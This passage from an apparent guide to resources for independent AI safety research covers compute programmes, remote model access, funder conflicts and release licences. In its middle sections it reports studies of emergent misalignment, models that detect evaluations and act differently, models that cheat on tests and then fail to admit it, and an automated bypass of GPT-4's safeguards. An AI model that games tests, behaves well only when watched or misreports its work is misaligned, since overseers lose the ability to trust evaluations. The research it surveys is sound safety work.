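### National computing programmes

Britain and the United States both give researchers free computing time on large public machines. The details for Britain come from *Isambard-AI and Zenith AIRR supercomputers*, by the British government's research funding body, UKRI, and Isambard's *Apply via time awarded by UKRI*. Isambard-AI is a supercomputer in Bristol with 5,448 Nvidia chips. In the United States, the National Science Foundation (NSF) runs the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR). The details for the United States come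 from *NSF Just Made the NAIRR Permanent*, a guide by Granted AI, which sells help with grant applications.

| Route | Who it is for | GPU-hours | Time to use them |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK Gateway | UK universities, companies and other organisations | up to 10,000 | 3 months |
| UK Rapid Access | small and medium UK organisations | up to 20,000 | 3 months |
| UK AI Open Access | projects in chosen areas of science | 50,000 to 1.4 million | 6 or 12 months |
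| US Start-Up | US universities, nonprofits, public agencies and startups | — | about 3 months |
| US Research Project | same as Start-Up | — | about 12 months |

The Gateway route is the best fit for a small British safety project. Its 10,000 GPU-hours would cost $43,900 at Runpod's H100 price, and successful applicants should have access about a month after applying. The lie detector team needs only about 2,100 GPU-hours, but over six months, and Gateway projects have to finish in three. Using all 10,000 GPU-hours in three months would take between four and five GPUs running day and night.

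UKRI gives Gateway applications a light review and sorts them into three tiers. The top tier gets computing first. If there isn't enough for everyone in that tier, UKRI allocates it partly by lottery and gives priority to people who haven't used the machines before. The middle tier may get some of what remains, also partly by lottery. Rejected applicants have to apply again to be reconsidered. One of the three criteria is how well the project supports the government's industrial strategy or other policies, so a safety team should explain how its project does this, even if it seems irrelevant to the research.

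The rules make it hard for people without an employer to apply. A project leader needs a contract that outlasts the project with an eligible organisation, and everyone on the team needs an official email address. UKRI listed charities and other nonprofits as eligible organisations in its November 2025 guidance. Having a charity handle its grant money might not make a team eligible unless the charity also gives the leader a contract.

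Most nonprofits also have to show that they are paying for part of the project, though universities are exempt. For a small organisation doing a feasibility study or industrial research, the free computing can make up at most 70% of the project's eligible costs. If the 10,000 hours were valued at $43,900, the organisation would have to fund at least another $18,800 itself. Salaries could easily cover this in a project like the lie detector, but a volunteer group might have no salaries to declare.

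According to UKRI, the much larger Open Access route was for subjects such as nuclear fusion, medicine and quantum technology, and its latest call closed on 17 July. AI safety was not a named priority.

British safety researchers may soon have another source of computing. In October 2026, Nvidia pledged computing that it valued at $250m over five years for UK research on the safety and security of AI agents. Most of it is for the wider research community, and the rest is for Imperial College London and for groups led by Oxford and University College London. At Runpod's price, $50m a year would keep about 1,300 H100s running continuously, though the number could be much lower if Nvidia used a higher price in its valuation. Manifund's November bulletin mentioned the pledge but no way to apply for a share.

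In the United States, applicants to NAIRR submit a form and a three-page description. Requests made by the 15th of one month get a decision by the end of the next, so applicants wait about six to eleven weeks. Start-Up allocations are for checking that the code runs and the idea is feasible, so they would suit a pilot.

NAIRR began as a pilot in January 2024 and supported about 900 research teams and educators in its first two and a half years, according to *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?*. The NSF has since awarded $35m for a permanent operations centre, which the San Diego Supercomputer Center will lead and run with a centre in Texas (SDSC, 2026). *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* warns that national machines do not automatically reach people who lack their own. From 2014 to 2023, researchers at the universities with the most research activity made up about 71% of users of the NSF's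 shared computers and used roughly three-quarters of the computing time. These universities also have more staff to help with applications.

### Studying a model on someone else's machine

Some open models are too large for a small team to run. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released in 2024, has 405 billion parameters, which take up 810 GB at two bytes each. It needs at least eleven H100s, which would cost about $48 an hour to rent, even when idle.

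The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF) runs such models for many researchers to share. The NSF gave Northeastern University $9m to build it, and the service was designed to use a cluster at the University of Illinois, according to NCSA's *DeltaAI Utilized in Groundbreaking Research Project to Democratize AI*. Unlike ordinary API access, NDIF lets users read and change a model's activations. *NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Prakash and colleagues, 2024) describes the software that makes this possible.

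A researcher writes code on a laptop, for instance to get the activations at layer 60 when the model finishes reading an answer. The software records the requested steps as a graph instead of running them immediately, then sends the graph to NDIF, where the model is already loaded across several GPUs. NDIF runs the model, carries out each step at the right layer, and returns only the results. The researcher could also have NDIF replace some activations with others to see how the model's answer changes.

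Anyone can register for a free key, according to NDIF's *NNsight*. The lie detector team could use it for the tests on a 70-billion-parameter model and save up to $1,756 in GPU rental. They could then repeat the tests on the 405-billion-parameter model, which their budget doesn't cover. The final activations from one layer for all 20,000 answers would take up about 0.66 GB, small enough to download to a laptop.

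NDIF's users share its machines and depend on its choice of models, although NDIF's *Unlock the mysteries inside large-scale AI* says they can also load other open models on demand. The service is built for running models, so a team that plans to do a lot of fine-tuning will still need its own GPUs or a service like Tinker.

### Support from the companies under study

A researcher who needs a company's money or models next year has a reason to choose questions the company likes and to word bad news gently, even if nobody at the company asks for this. This may affect the choice of topic more than the results, and the effect on topics may be harder to notice because no one sees the studies that researchers decided not to propose.

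The usual reply is that only the companies can provide this computing and model access. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*, which announced its £5.6m for the Alignment Project, argued that frontier labs are uniquely placed to do work that needs frontier models and a lot of computing. It described outsiders as particularly valuable for conceptual and theoretical work, and for ideas that don't match any one company's plans. There is some truth in this, but the division of labour is convenient for OpenAI, because if outsiders mostly do theory, the company's own staff will do most of the research on its best models.

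OpenAI's contribution is about 21% of the project's £27m, enough for roughly 12 grants of average size. The company said its money did not influence the selection process and only allowed AISI to fund more proposals that experts had already reviewed. The timing supports this, since applications had closed five months before AISI announced the new money. However, *How to apply* says each funder "may review and score applications according to their own criteria". OpenAI may never have used this right, but outsiders can't check, and OpenAI's assurance was about a round that was nearly over. Applicants to the second round would know from the start that AISI lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and AWS as backers.

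Some funders try to stay independent. Astralis refuses money from major AI companies and their employees, from governments, and from political parties active in AI policy. It has more than a dozen donors, none of them dominant, and by August 2026 it had raised more than $60m for the year, so a funder can grow without company money. But Astralis mostly supports safety and governance work in Europe and Asia, and it can't give anyone access to a closed model.

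By default, Coefficient Giving donates its shares in AI companies to the Against Malaria Foundation, which reports that Coefficient Giving expects these investments to total hundreds of millions of dollars before the end of 2027. Giving the shares away removes the direct financial interest, but a weaker one may remain, because Coefficient Giving also makes large grants to the foundation and might need to give it less if the shares did well.

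A company's interests can also affect who is eligible for its funding. Mercor, which supplies experts to AI companies, announced a $5m safety fund in September 2026 that can pay for researchers' time and API use. Startups that sell AI training data cannot apply. This matters little to most researchers, but it appears to exclude Mercor's competitors.

Public programmes still involve the companies. Nvidia, OpenAI and Microsoft were partners in the NAIRR pilot, according to GovExec (2026), and Nvidia is a partner in the British programme. Nvidia made all ten of the most common types of GPU in the papers that Hao and colleagues studied.

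The claim that nobody else can help is therefore right about access to closed models and mostly wrong about computing. The lie detector team could rent GPUs, use a public machine or run its tests through NDIF. It needs a frontier company only for its research agents and for comparing its probe with the best closed models, which it expects to cost $1,040. It could pay the normal price for both, though it would still need the company's permission.

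There is little direct evidence on whether company support changes what safety researchers find. Thinking Machines asked for research on making open-weight models safer soon after releasing its own, so the topic suits its business. But it also invited researchers to estimate the worst harm a released model could do, and said negative results could be useful. Researchers using the Center for AI Safety's independent cluster found an automatic way to bypass the safeguards on OpenAI's GPT-4. The result was embarrassing for OpenAI, but it doesn't prove that company-funded researchers would have withheld the finding.

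A better test would compare studies of the same question with and without company support. This would be difficult now because only about 15% of the papers in Hao and colleagues' full collection listed their funders. Of those, 29% had company funding, 86% had government funding and 10% had foundation funding. Funders could make the comparison possible by requiring grantees to disclose credits and free access as well as cash.

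### When access stops

Researchers can lose access to a model in the middle of a project. Foresight Institute's *AI for Science & Safety Nodes RFP* refers to "the Mythos situation", named after one of Anthropic's models, in which researchers lost access to models overnight with little explanation. Foresight gives this as an example of what can happen when governments step in. It also complains that the US Department of Commerce put export controls on two models with little notice. Government intervention may therefore prevent a company from giving researchers access even when it wants to.

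Ordinary business decisions can have a similar effect. OpenAI has closed fine-tuning to new users, so new teams can't repeat earlier experiments that relied on it. The Frontier Model Forum's safety fund, which the companies helped to set up with more than $10m, appears to be winding down and, as of November 2026, had announced no new grants that year.

Terms of use are a particular problem for safety testing because the tests can look like misuse. A researcher who wants to know whether a model will help with a cyberattack has to send it the kind of request an attacker would. If the company's filters flag the account, the researcher may lose access and have to abandon the study, so a careful researcher might avoid the most important questions.

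One proposed solution is a safe harbour, in which a company promises not to suspend or sue people who test its models in good faith and follow agreed rules, such as reporting serious flaws privately first. The company would still have to decide who counts as a good-faith researcher. If it accepted only people from well-known institutions, independent researchers would gain little, so an outside body might be a better judge. A safe harbour would not help with export controls.

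Another proposal is to let researchers study closed models the way NDIF lets them study open ones. *NDIF resilient ecosystem* presents this as a compromise between releasing a model's weights and keeping everything private, because researchers could examine and alter the model's activations without holding the weights. The company that owns the model would have to trust the service's security, and might worry that the activations would reveal trade secrets. It could limit how much data each researcher downloaded, but that would give the company some control over what researchers could discover.

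Until companies offer such protection, a team can reduce the risk by building its main result on a model whose weights it can download and keep. The team can also run any comparisons with closed models early and save every output with the model's exact version and the date. If the lie detector team lost access to Fable 5.2 in the fourth month, it would still have its probe, its tests on open models and at least one complete comparison to publish.

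## What experiments on small open models can show about frontier models

The lie detector team plans to do most of its work on an 8-billion-parameter model because experiments on it are cheap. Few people need a lie detector for a model that small, so the result is useful mainly if it also holds for the much larger models that companies deploy. The team has to say exactly what it expects to hold for those larger models.

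| What should carry over | Example | What would show it |
|---|---|---|
| A behaviour | training on bad examples makes a model behave badly elsewhere | the same training has the same effect on the larger model, compared with a control |
| A method | a probe catches false answers | the probe still does as well against the alternatives |
| A trend | the probe improves as models grow | the team predicts the larger model's score before measuring it |

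Evidence for one of these claims is weak evidence for the others. For example, a large model might lie as often as a small one, but in a way that the small model's probe does not detect.

### Emergent misalignment

In early 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o to write code with security holes. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code, suggesting, for instance, that AI should enslave humans. They called this effect emergent misalignment. Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION*, a summary of the version of the paper published in *Nature* in 2026, reports that the fine-tuned model gave bad answers to unrelated questions 20% of the time and the original model never did. The 20% came from eight questions chosen because they showed interesting behaviour. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) notes that the rate was 6% on 48 questions fixed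 in advance.

Turner and colleagues (2025) reproduced the effect in a small, controlled setup with new training data, including bad medical advice and risky financial advice. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) used the financial data to reproduce it again in a 14-billion-parameter model, with only a very small low-rank addition to the model's weights.

These studies tested whether a finding from a large model also appears in smaller ones. A team with a small budget needs to know whether it would have found the effect if it had started with small models. Schreiber and Goldstein trained GPT-4o and 12 open models, from 4 billion to 671 billion parameters, on insecure code. They compared each model with a copy trained on secure code and repeated the open-model experiments with a second random seed.

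GPT-4o showed the effect again. Of the 12 open models, two showed it with both seeds and three with only one. The two that showed it with both seeds were the only open models above 200 billion parameters that had already had safety training. A team that tried insecure code on an 8-billion-parameter model would probably have found nothing and dropped the idea.

Training on bad medical advice, by contrast, produced emergent misalignment in all 12 models, and the effect was stronger in larger ones (a correlation of 0.90 with size, compared with 0.67 for code). So small models can show emergent misalignment if the team picks the right data. But advice that endangers patients is close to the questions about harm that Schreiber and Goldstein used as their test, so the small models may have generalised less than the result suggests.

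The trend is harder to detect in small models. According to Schreiber and Goldstein, an earlier study of models with 1 billion to 32 billion parameters found a weak tendency for larger models to be less misaligned, though it was not statistically significant. Extrapolating from those models would have predicted the opposite of the later correlation. That correlation also depends heavily on a few very large models, and GPT-4o's size is an outside estimate.

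Schreiber and Goldstein also found a lesson in small open models that carried over to GPT-4o. The open models had learned an average of 93% of the coding task before misalignment appeared, so stopping training early usually avoided it. OpenAI's service did not let them save GPT-4o partway through training, so they trained it more gently instead, at 3% of the default learning rate. This removed 76.5% of the misalignment and kept 97.7% of the performance on the task.

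Open weights also let researchers study why a model becomes misaligned. Giordani (2025), in *Re-Emergent Misalignment*, compared a 32-billion-parameter model before safety training, after it, and after further training on insecure code. The last version assigned a harmful sentence about the same probability as the first, which suggests that the insecure code undid the safety training rather than teaching the model something new. Schreiber and Goldstein later found that models with better initial alignment deteriorated more. This fits Giordani's explanation, though such models might instead be more sensitive to any fine-tuning.

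Other results on small models have been fragile. Rao and colleagues found that about 40 examples of good financial advice corrected their misaligned model and seemed to protect it from further bad training. Then they noticed that the good answers were much longer than the bad ones. After they matched the lengths, they could misalign the model again. A sudden internal change that Turner and colleagues had linked to misalignment appeared in the first phase of training but not in later phases.

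Differences in how studies measure misalignment can also be mistaken for effects of model size. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, tested eight open models on 13 datasets and warned that reported rates depend on the questions, the judge and the cut-off for a bad answer. Changing the questions alone lowered the original result from 20% to 6%. A difference between a small-model result from one study and a large-model result from another therefore isn't enough to establish a trend with size.

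### An interpretability signal that moves and fades

*Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* (Manek, 2026) describes work similar to what the lie detector team plans to do. Manek, an independent researcher, built probes to detect whether a prompt came from a test or from ordinary use. The probe score below is the chance that the probe correctly ranks a random pair of prompts, one of each kind, so guessing would score 0.5. The depth of the best layer runs from 0 at the model's input to 1 at its output. The last column shows how often the model classified the prompt correctly when asked.

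| Model | Probe score | Depth of best layer | Correct when asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5, 0.5 billion | 0.711 | 0.33 | 56.0% |
| Qwen 2.5, 1.5 billion | 0.791 | 0.96 | 49.2% |
| Qwen 2.5, 3 billion | 0.792 | 0.97 | 47.5% |
| Qwen 2.5, 7 billion | 0.690 | 0.56 | 59.0% |
| Qwen 2.5, 14 billion | 0.754 | 0.02 | 61.5% |
| Qwen 2.5, 32 billion | 0.730 | 0.03 | 58.8% |
| Gemma 2, 2 billion | 0.756 | 0.89 | 77.0% |
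| Gemma 2, 9 billion | 0.660 | 0.98 | 61.0% |
| Gemma 2, 27 billion | 0.586 | 0.30 | 50.7% |

In the Gemma models, the signal fades as size increases, and the largest model does little better than chance when asked. In the Qwen models, the score rises, falls and partly recovers. With 200 prompts of each kind, each score has a margin of error of roughly 0.05, so the recovery could be luck, but the fall between 3 billion and 7 billion parameters is probably real. The best layer also moves from near the output to near the input, so a team that chose its layer on the 3-billion-parameter model would be using the wrong one on the largest.

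Chaudhary and colleagues had reached a different conclusion in *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025), which covers 15 models of up to 70 billion parameters. They fitted one smooth curve across several model families and left out Qwen because its results looked anomalous. Manek argues that such a curve hides what happens within each family. The criticism is fair, although the earlier study did include five sizes of Gemma 3.

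Interpretability methods can also disappoint for reasons unrelated to model size. Open Philanthropy's guide describes a sparse autoencoder that reduced bias no better than a reworded prompt. Other methods haven't been tested on larger models. Schreiber and Goldstein report that one method using sparse autoencoders reduced emergent misalignment about tenfold in models with 24 billion and 32 billion parameters. But researchers have to train and interpret new autoencoders for each model, and insecure code causes emergent misalignment most consistently in models several times larger.

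### Behaviours that appear first in the strongest models

Some behaviours are too rare in weaker models to study. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in early 2025, spontaneously recognised tests about 1% to 2% of the time, and that an experimental model later reached 20.6%. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that in Anthropic's audits of Claude Mythos 5.2, awareness of being tested shaped a choice the model made in 43% of transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. Both sources show a rise, but they measure different things, so their figures don't give a single growth rate.

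Models' suspicion that they are being tested affects results in ways that a less suspicious model could not reveal. OpenAI compared how often six of its models respected warnings in a test and in real use. The models voiced suspicion in 57% to 84% of test cases and only 5% to 24% of real ones, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026). They respected warnings less often in the test, by 10 to 37 percentage points. Models that correctly identified the purpose of the test respected the warning 61.3% of the time, compared with 22.8% for those that interpreted their task as resisting malicious instructions.

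A finding can become outdated within days. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports that adding a line telling Claude Fable 5.2 that its task was part of a benchmark cut its cheating from 34% to 7%. The same line had barely affected Fable 5.1, which went from 57% to 53%. Four days earlier, peralice had published a post about models that often keep cheating when a test is obvious. The new experiment was small and used one artificial task.

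Size alone doesn't explain these differences. AISI tested five leading models and found that all of them cheated, but stronger models did not cheat more, according to Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026). AISI thought training mattered more than capability. Researchers in India found that telling ten models they were being monitored changed how often they followed instructions by about 5 to 50 points, with no direct link to model size, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *دراسة*. A small open model may therefore lack a frontier behaviour because its developer trained it differently, and testing a larger model from the same developer would not correct for this.

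Open models can also acquire these behaviours later. In June, *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reported that Chinese models had gone from almost no awareness of tests to nearly as much as American models in a few months. According to *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026), these models included Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, both of which have open weights.

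### How far behind are open models?

The gap between open and frontier models limits how soon outside researchers can study the internal workings behind a new behaviour. From January to May 2026, the best open models trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months on Epoch AI's general capability index. The difference was 8 points, about the same as between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

How far open-weight models lag behind frontier models depends on the skill. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the lag at six to seven months for cyberattacks as of October 2026. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from summer 2026, puts it at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. Both figures measure ability, and nobody seems to have made a similar index for behaviours such as deception.

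For a small team, the more important gap is often between the best open model and the one it can afford. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) puts Kimi K3 at 2.8 trillion parameters. At two bytes each, they would fill the memory of 70 H100s, which cost about $307 an hour. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics card match the frontier's performance within a year. But researchers often use older models because tools and earlier results already exist for them. All the models in Manek's June 2026 study date from 2024, so the choice of models added far more to the study's lag behind the frontier than the gap itself did.

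### Is research on small models out of date?

One view is that outside teams should do cheap, fundamental work and leave the newest models to the companies. A small model lets them repeat an experiment with many seeds, change one thing at a time and inspect the weights. Giordani and Manek each published as sole authors. AISI notes that some safety research, including some of its own, needs open weights, and that nobody can change or withdraw a model once researchers have downloaded it.

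The opposing view is that teams without frontier access study problems that have already changed. OpenAI, which has an interest in how people judge its models, makes part of this argument in *How we measure alignment*, where it says a test that seems realistic to one generation of models may look artificial to the next. Apollo Research (2026) warns that a deceptive model that recognises tests might behave well in them and differently once deployed, and that stronger models will probably hide this better. If so, a company may learn little about its newest model from a method that catches a small model's crude deception.

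Even a company that can test today's frontier model has to guess about the next one. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale.

A team that wants to know how often current models cheat has to test those models, which it can often do through an API. Explaining why training causes misalignment requires training many models, so a team with that goal should start with small ones. Its explanation is most useful when it leads to a prediction that someone can check on a larger model, as Schreiber and Goldstein did with GPT-4o.

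### Testing at three or more sizes

A practical rule is to test the effect on at least three sizes of model, because two can't show whether a trend bends, and to report the trend. The models should come from one family, so that their training is as similar as possible, and the sizes should be far apart. If Manek had tested only the three smallest Qwen models, the signal would have seemed to strengthen with size.

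The extra cost is usually modest. In the earlier project with 30 model organisms, for example, all model sizes can use the same $330 of training conversations. The totals below include that data and the same 3.3-fold allowance for slow code and failed runs.

| Sizes tested | Ideal GPU cost | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 7 billion only | $115 | $710 |
| 1.5, 7 and 32 billion | $667 | $2,530 |
| All six Qwen 2.5 sizes | $955 | $3,480 |
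| 1.5, 7 and 32 billion, plus Qwen3-235B | $1,029 | $3,730 |

Testing three sizes instead of one adds $1,820 in computing costs, or 1.4% of a $132,000 budget. Qwen3-235B, one of the two models that consistently showed emergent misalignment, is cheap to run for its size because it uses only 22 billion of its 235 billion parameters for each token. All 235 billion still have to fit in memory, which takes about eight H100s, and a small team may run such a model much less efficiently than assumed here. If a researcher paid $50 an hour spends an extra week getting the larger models to work, that adds another $2,000, which is more than the added computing.

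The computing needed to train a model from scratch rises with the square of its size. If a team is training a 7-billion-parameter model, also training models with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters adds only about 20% to the computing, but adding one with 14 billion would take four times as much as the original run. Such a team should add smaller sizes first.

The lie detector team already plans to use models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. Collecting activations from a third model, with 1 billion parameters, would cost a few cents more in computing, and the team could try the 405-billion-parameter model through NDIF. It should choose the best layer separately for each model, using answers left out of the final test, and write down its prediction for the largest model before running it. If the probe scored 0.80, 0.78 and 0.71 as the models grew, the team should report all three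 scores, because the average, 0.76, would hide the decline that matters most to a company with a much larger model.

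## What independent projects release and what funders require

The lie detector team's paper would describe its method and give a score for each model. Anyone who wanted to try the probe on a newer model would have to rewrite the code, collect thousands of true and false answers, and guess the settings the paper left out. The team can save them this work by releasing the code, answers, and settings as well. The sizes below come from the projects priced earlier, at two bytes per parameter. A checkpoint is a copy of a model's weights saved partway through training.

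| Release | Approximate size | What it allows that the paper does not |
|---|---|---|
| Code | under 1 MB | rerun the experiment, find mistakes, try the method on another model |
| Training data, 20,000 answers | 16 MB | train a new copy, look for flaws in the examples |
| Evaluation set | a few MB | test another method on exactly the same questions |
| One sparse autoencoder | 1.1 GB | study a model's features without training anything |
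| One fine-tuned model, 8 billion parameters | 16 GB | examine the exact model that misbehaved |
| 154 checkpoints, 7 billion parameters | 2.2 TB | see when in training an ability or fault appeared |

Readers can find problems in a dataset that they would miss in a description of it. For example, the good financial advice that seemed to fix Rao and colleagues' misaligned model was much longer than the bad advice. A reader with both sets of answers can compare their lengths in a minute, but couldn't guess the difference from a paper that called them "good" and "bad".

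Releasing weights matters because retraining may not produce the same model. Three of Schreiber and Goldstein's models became misaligned with only one of two random seeds, so a researcher who retrained one of them on the published data might get a well-behaved model and be unable to study the misalignment. A team that used low-rank fine-tuning can share just the small added matrices, about 130 MB for an 8-billion-parameter model, which others can attach to their own copy of the original model.

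An evaluation set loses some of its value when it becomes public, because later models may train on the questions. A team can publish most of the set and keep the rest private to check whether a model has trained on the public questions.

### How openness became usual

Developers of language models seldom released checkpoints before 2023, when the nonprofit EleutherAI published Pythia. Pythia consists of 16 models in eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters. EleutherAI trained each size once on a large collection of text called the Pile and once on a version without duplicates. It released 154 checkpoints of every model, 2,464 in all, under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence. Models trained on the same version received the text in the same order, so a researcher can work out which text a model had been trained on by any checkpoint.

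Others soon built on Pythia. Cunningham and colleagues (2023) used two of its smaller models in one of the first papers to train sparse autoencoders on language models. In *PolyPythias* (2025), van der Wal and colleagues added 45 training runs with new random seeds so that researchers could tell which findings depended on the seed. Open Philanthropy's 2025 call asked applicants with new, more transparent designs to aim for a model of at least Pythia's level.

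The Pile, a training dataset, included a collection of pirated books called Books3. The site hosting the Pile removed Books3 in 2023 after a complaint from a Danish anti-piracy group. The models trained on the Pile are still online, but the full original dataset is no longer available from its official host.

Small teams also benefited from shared software. Neel Nanda's TransformerLens, first released in 2022, lets researchers read and change activations in many open models through the same interface. Joseph Bloom's SAELens similarly helps them train and load sparse autoencoders. Both are free under the MIT licence, which allows almost any use.

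In 2024, Google DeepMind released the Gemma Scope autoencoders, which small teams could not have afforded to make. Their CC BY 4.0 licence requires only that users give credit and note changes. Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope 2 in December 2025.

In March 2025, Anthropic's researchers described a way to trace the steps by which a model reaches an answer. They had worked mainly on one of the company's closed models, so outsiders could not repeat the experiments. Two months later, Michael Hanna and Mateusz Piotrowski, participants in Anthropic's fellowship programme, released circuit-tracer, an MIT-licensed library that applies the method to open models.

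The library replaces parts of each layer with transcoders, small networks that imitate those parts using features that are easier to interpret. It then calculates how much each active feature contributes to later features and to the next word, drops the weak connections, and draws the rest as a graph. A researcher can test the graph by switching a feature off and checking whether the answer changes as predicted. For one of Google's models, the library uses transcoders that Google had released with Gemma Scope, so the fellows did not have to train them.

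People can explore these graphs on Neuronpedia, a website that Johnny Lin started in 2023 for looking up features and the text that activates them. Lin's team released the site's code under the MIT licence in 2025, so another group could run a copy if the original closed. That August, researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, EleutherAI, the interpretability company Goodfire and Neuronpedia published a joint review of what they had learned from tracing circuits.

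Such chains of reuse are better evidence of a tool's value than download counts, because one laboratory's automated tests may download the same model hundreds of times, while a researcher may download it once and use it in several papers. The chains also show how much independent research relies on companies, which supplied the autoencoders and many of the underlying models.

In 2026, outside researchers continued to build on earlier releases. Rao and colleagues used Turner and colleagues' financial data, and *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* tested collections published by other groups. Nobody seems to keep a register of what independent groups release, so it is harder to say how much they released themselves that year. Much of the newest funding has also had little time to produce anything. AISI announced its first Alignment Project awards in February 2026, and its *The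 Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) recommended that projects last 6 to 24 months, so some may not finish until 2028.

### What funders ask for

The Foresight Institute has the simplest rule. Recipients under its 2026 call must open-source their code, data and outputs. Foresight does not specify a licence, a deadline or any exceptions, so a team could satisfy the wording by uploading undocumented code on the last day of the grant. Recipients can ask Foresight not to list their project on its website, but the call does not say that this exempts them from releasing the work.

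Google.org, Google's charitable arm, sets much more detailed conditions. It helps fund a call for research on the safety of interacting AI systems, which offers grants of up to $1m, according to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World*. Under the foundation's *Google Funding Conditions*, recipients of Google.org's money must release code under Apache 2.0 and most other work under CC BY 4.0. They must also make their data free and easy to find, subject to privacy law, and may not apply for patents on the work.

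Recipients must apply these licences within three months of creating the work, not of publishing the paper. If the lie detector team wrote its main code in the first month, it would have to release the code by the fourth, two months before the project ended. Other researchers could then find mistakes early, but a rival could also publish first. Applicants can opt out of these conditions and remain eligible for money from the call's other funders.

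Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) funds AISI's grants under a standard agreement. Recipients own what they produce but give the government a permanent, free, worldwide licence to use it in support of other projects, including the right to publish it, sell it or license it to others. The intellectual property clause does not require recipients to release anything, but the government could publish a tool that its creators had decided to keep private.

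DSIT defines the licensed material as everything the recipient produces during the funding period. Read literally, this definition could include an unrelated program the recipient wrote in those months. The government may not intend this, because the agreement treats work unconnected with the grant as the recipient's own background property. Applicants have reason to ask which reading applies, since UK AISI says the agreement is not negotiable. Other funders in the coalition may use different terms.

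In August 2025, AISI told applicants it would decide any limits on publication case by case, depending on the funder and the type of project. Companies that took venture capital through the programme might face extra limits on commercial or sensitive information. AISI accepts papers, code, simulations and prototypes as results, so a project can meet its obligations without releasing all of them. But its reviewers consider how applicants plan to share their findings, which gives applicants some reason to offer to release more.

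Schmidt Sciences' *Professional Ethics & Code of Conduct Policy* describes the organisation's mission as making sure that knowledge "is shared openly for the benefit of all", but neither the policy nor the organisation's calls for research on trustworthy AI and interpretability set rules on licences or release. According to its *Science of Trustworthy AI Program Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), an award made as a gift comes with a simple letter, whereas one made as a grant comes with a signed contract that includes intellectual property clauses.

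| Funder | Must recipients release their work? | Ownership and licences |
|---|---|---|
| Foresight Institute, 2026 call | yes | no licence named |
| Google.org, joint call | yes, within three months of creation | Apache 2.0 or CC BY 4.0, no patents |
| DSIT, Alignment Project | no general rule stated, publication limits vary | recipient owns, government has a broad licence |
| Schmidt Sciences, 2026 calls | not stated | contract terms for grants, not stated for gifts |
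| Coefficient Giving, 2025 call | not stated | not stated |
| AI Safety Fund, grantee announcement | not stated | not stated |
| Transformative AI Fund | no published terms found | no published terms found |

Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) published a call that covered budgets, deadlines and overheads in detail but not what recipients should release. The Frontier Model Forum named the AI Safety Fund's grantees but gave no release terms. Any of these funders may add conditions in the grant agreement, so applicants should ask for a copy before promising collaborators anything.

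Funders who let researchers choose what to release avoid forcing them to publish material that could do harm, but they also make it easy for a team to publish only its paper. A funder could ask every applicant for a short release plan covering what the team will publish, when, and why it will hold anything back. The lie detector team could write one in perhaps an hour, and the funder could compare the plan with the final report.

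### Choosing a licence

Putting code on a public website does not make it open source. Without a licence, copyright law generally prohibits other people from copying or changing it, even if its authors would be happy with that.

| Licence | Common use | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| MIT | code | keep the copyright notice and licence text |
| Apache 2.0 | code and model weights | keep notices and mark changed files; contributors also grant patent rights |
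| GPL | code | anyone who distributes a changed version must share its source code under the same licence |
| CC BY 4.0 | papers, data, some weights | credit the creator and note changes |
| CC BY-NC 4.0 | papers and data | same as CC BY 4.0, but no commercial use |

For most safety tools, an MIT or Apache 2.0 licence is the sensible choice. A ban on commercial use could stop an AI company's safety staff from using a tool such as a lie detector on the models that matter most. Universities don't always agree. In its *Open Science Policies*, Harvard's Kempner Institute, which researches AI, promises free use of its intellectual property for academic and noncommercial purposes, though it prefers open-source licences for new software.

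A team that fine-tunes another developer's model also has to follow that model's licence. Meta's licence for Llama 3.1 lets people share altered versions, but they must pass on the licence, display "Built with Llama" and begin the new model's name with "Llama". Users must also avoid the uses Meta lists as forbidden. Google's terms for Gemma 2 and Gemma 3 require anyone who shares an altered model to pass on Google's restrictions. The team cannot remove these conditions by putting an MIT licence on its own release.

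Licence terms can differ within one family of models. Of the six sizes of Qwen 2.5 that Manek tested, Alibaba released five under Apache 2.0, but the 3-billion-parameter model has a research licence that forbids commercial use. A team that made model organisms from all six would need to label the 3-billion-parameter one separately.

The licence terms a project inherits from its base model can conflict with a funder's terms. A recipient of Google.org's money who fine-tuned Llama could release its training code under Apache 2.0, but it has no right to put the same licence on Meta's weights. The recipient should settle this with the funder before choosing a model. The simplest solution is to start from a model under Apache 2.0 or MIT.

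It is less clear whether a probe counts as an altered version of the model it reads. The lie detector's probe is a list of about 4,000 numbers and contains none of the model's weights, but the team calculated those numbers from the model's activations. Google did not face this question with Gemma Scope because it owned both the models and the autoencoders. An outside team can name the base model and its licence, then license only what it created.

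### Who pays after the grant ends

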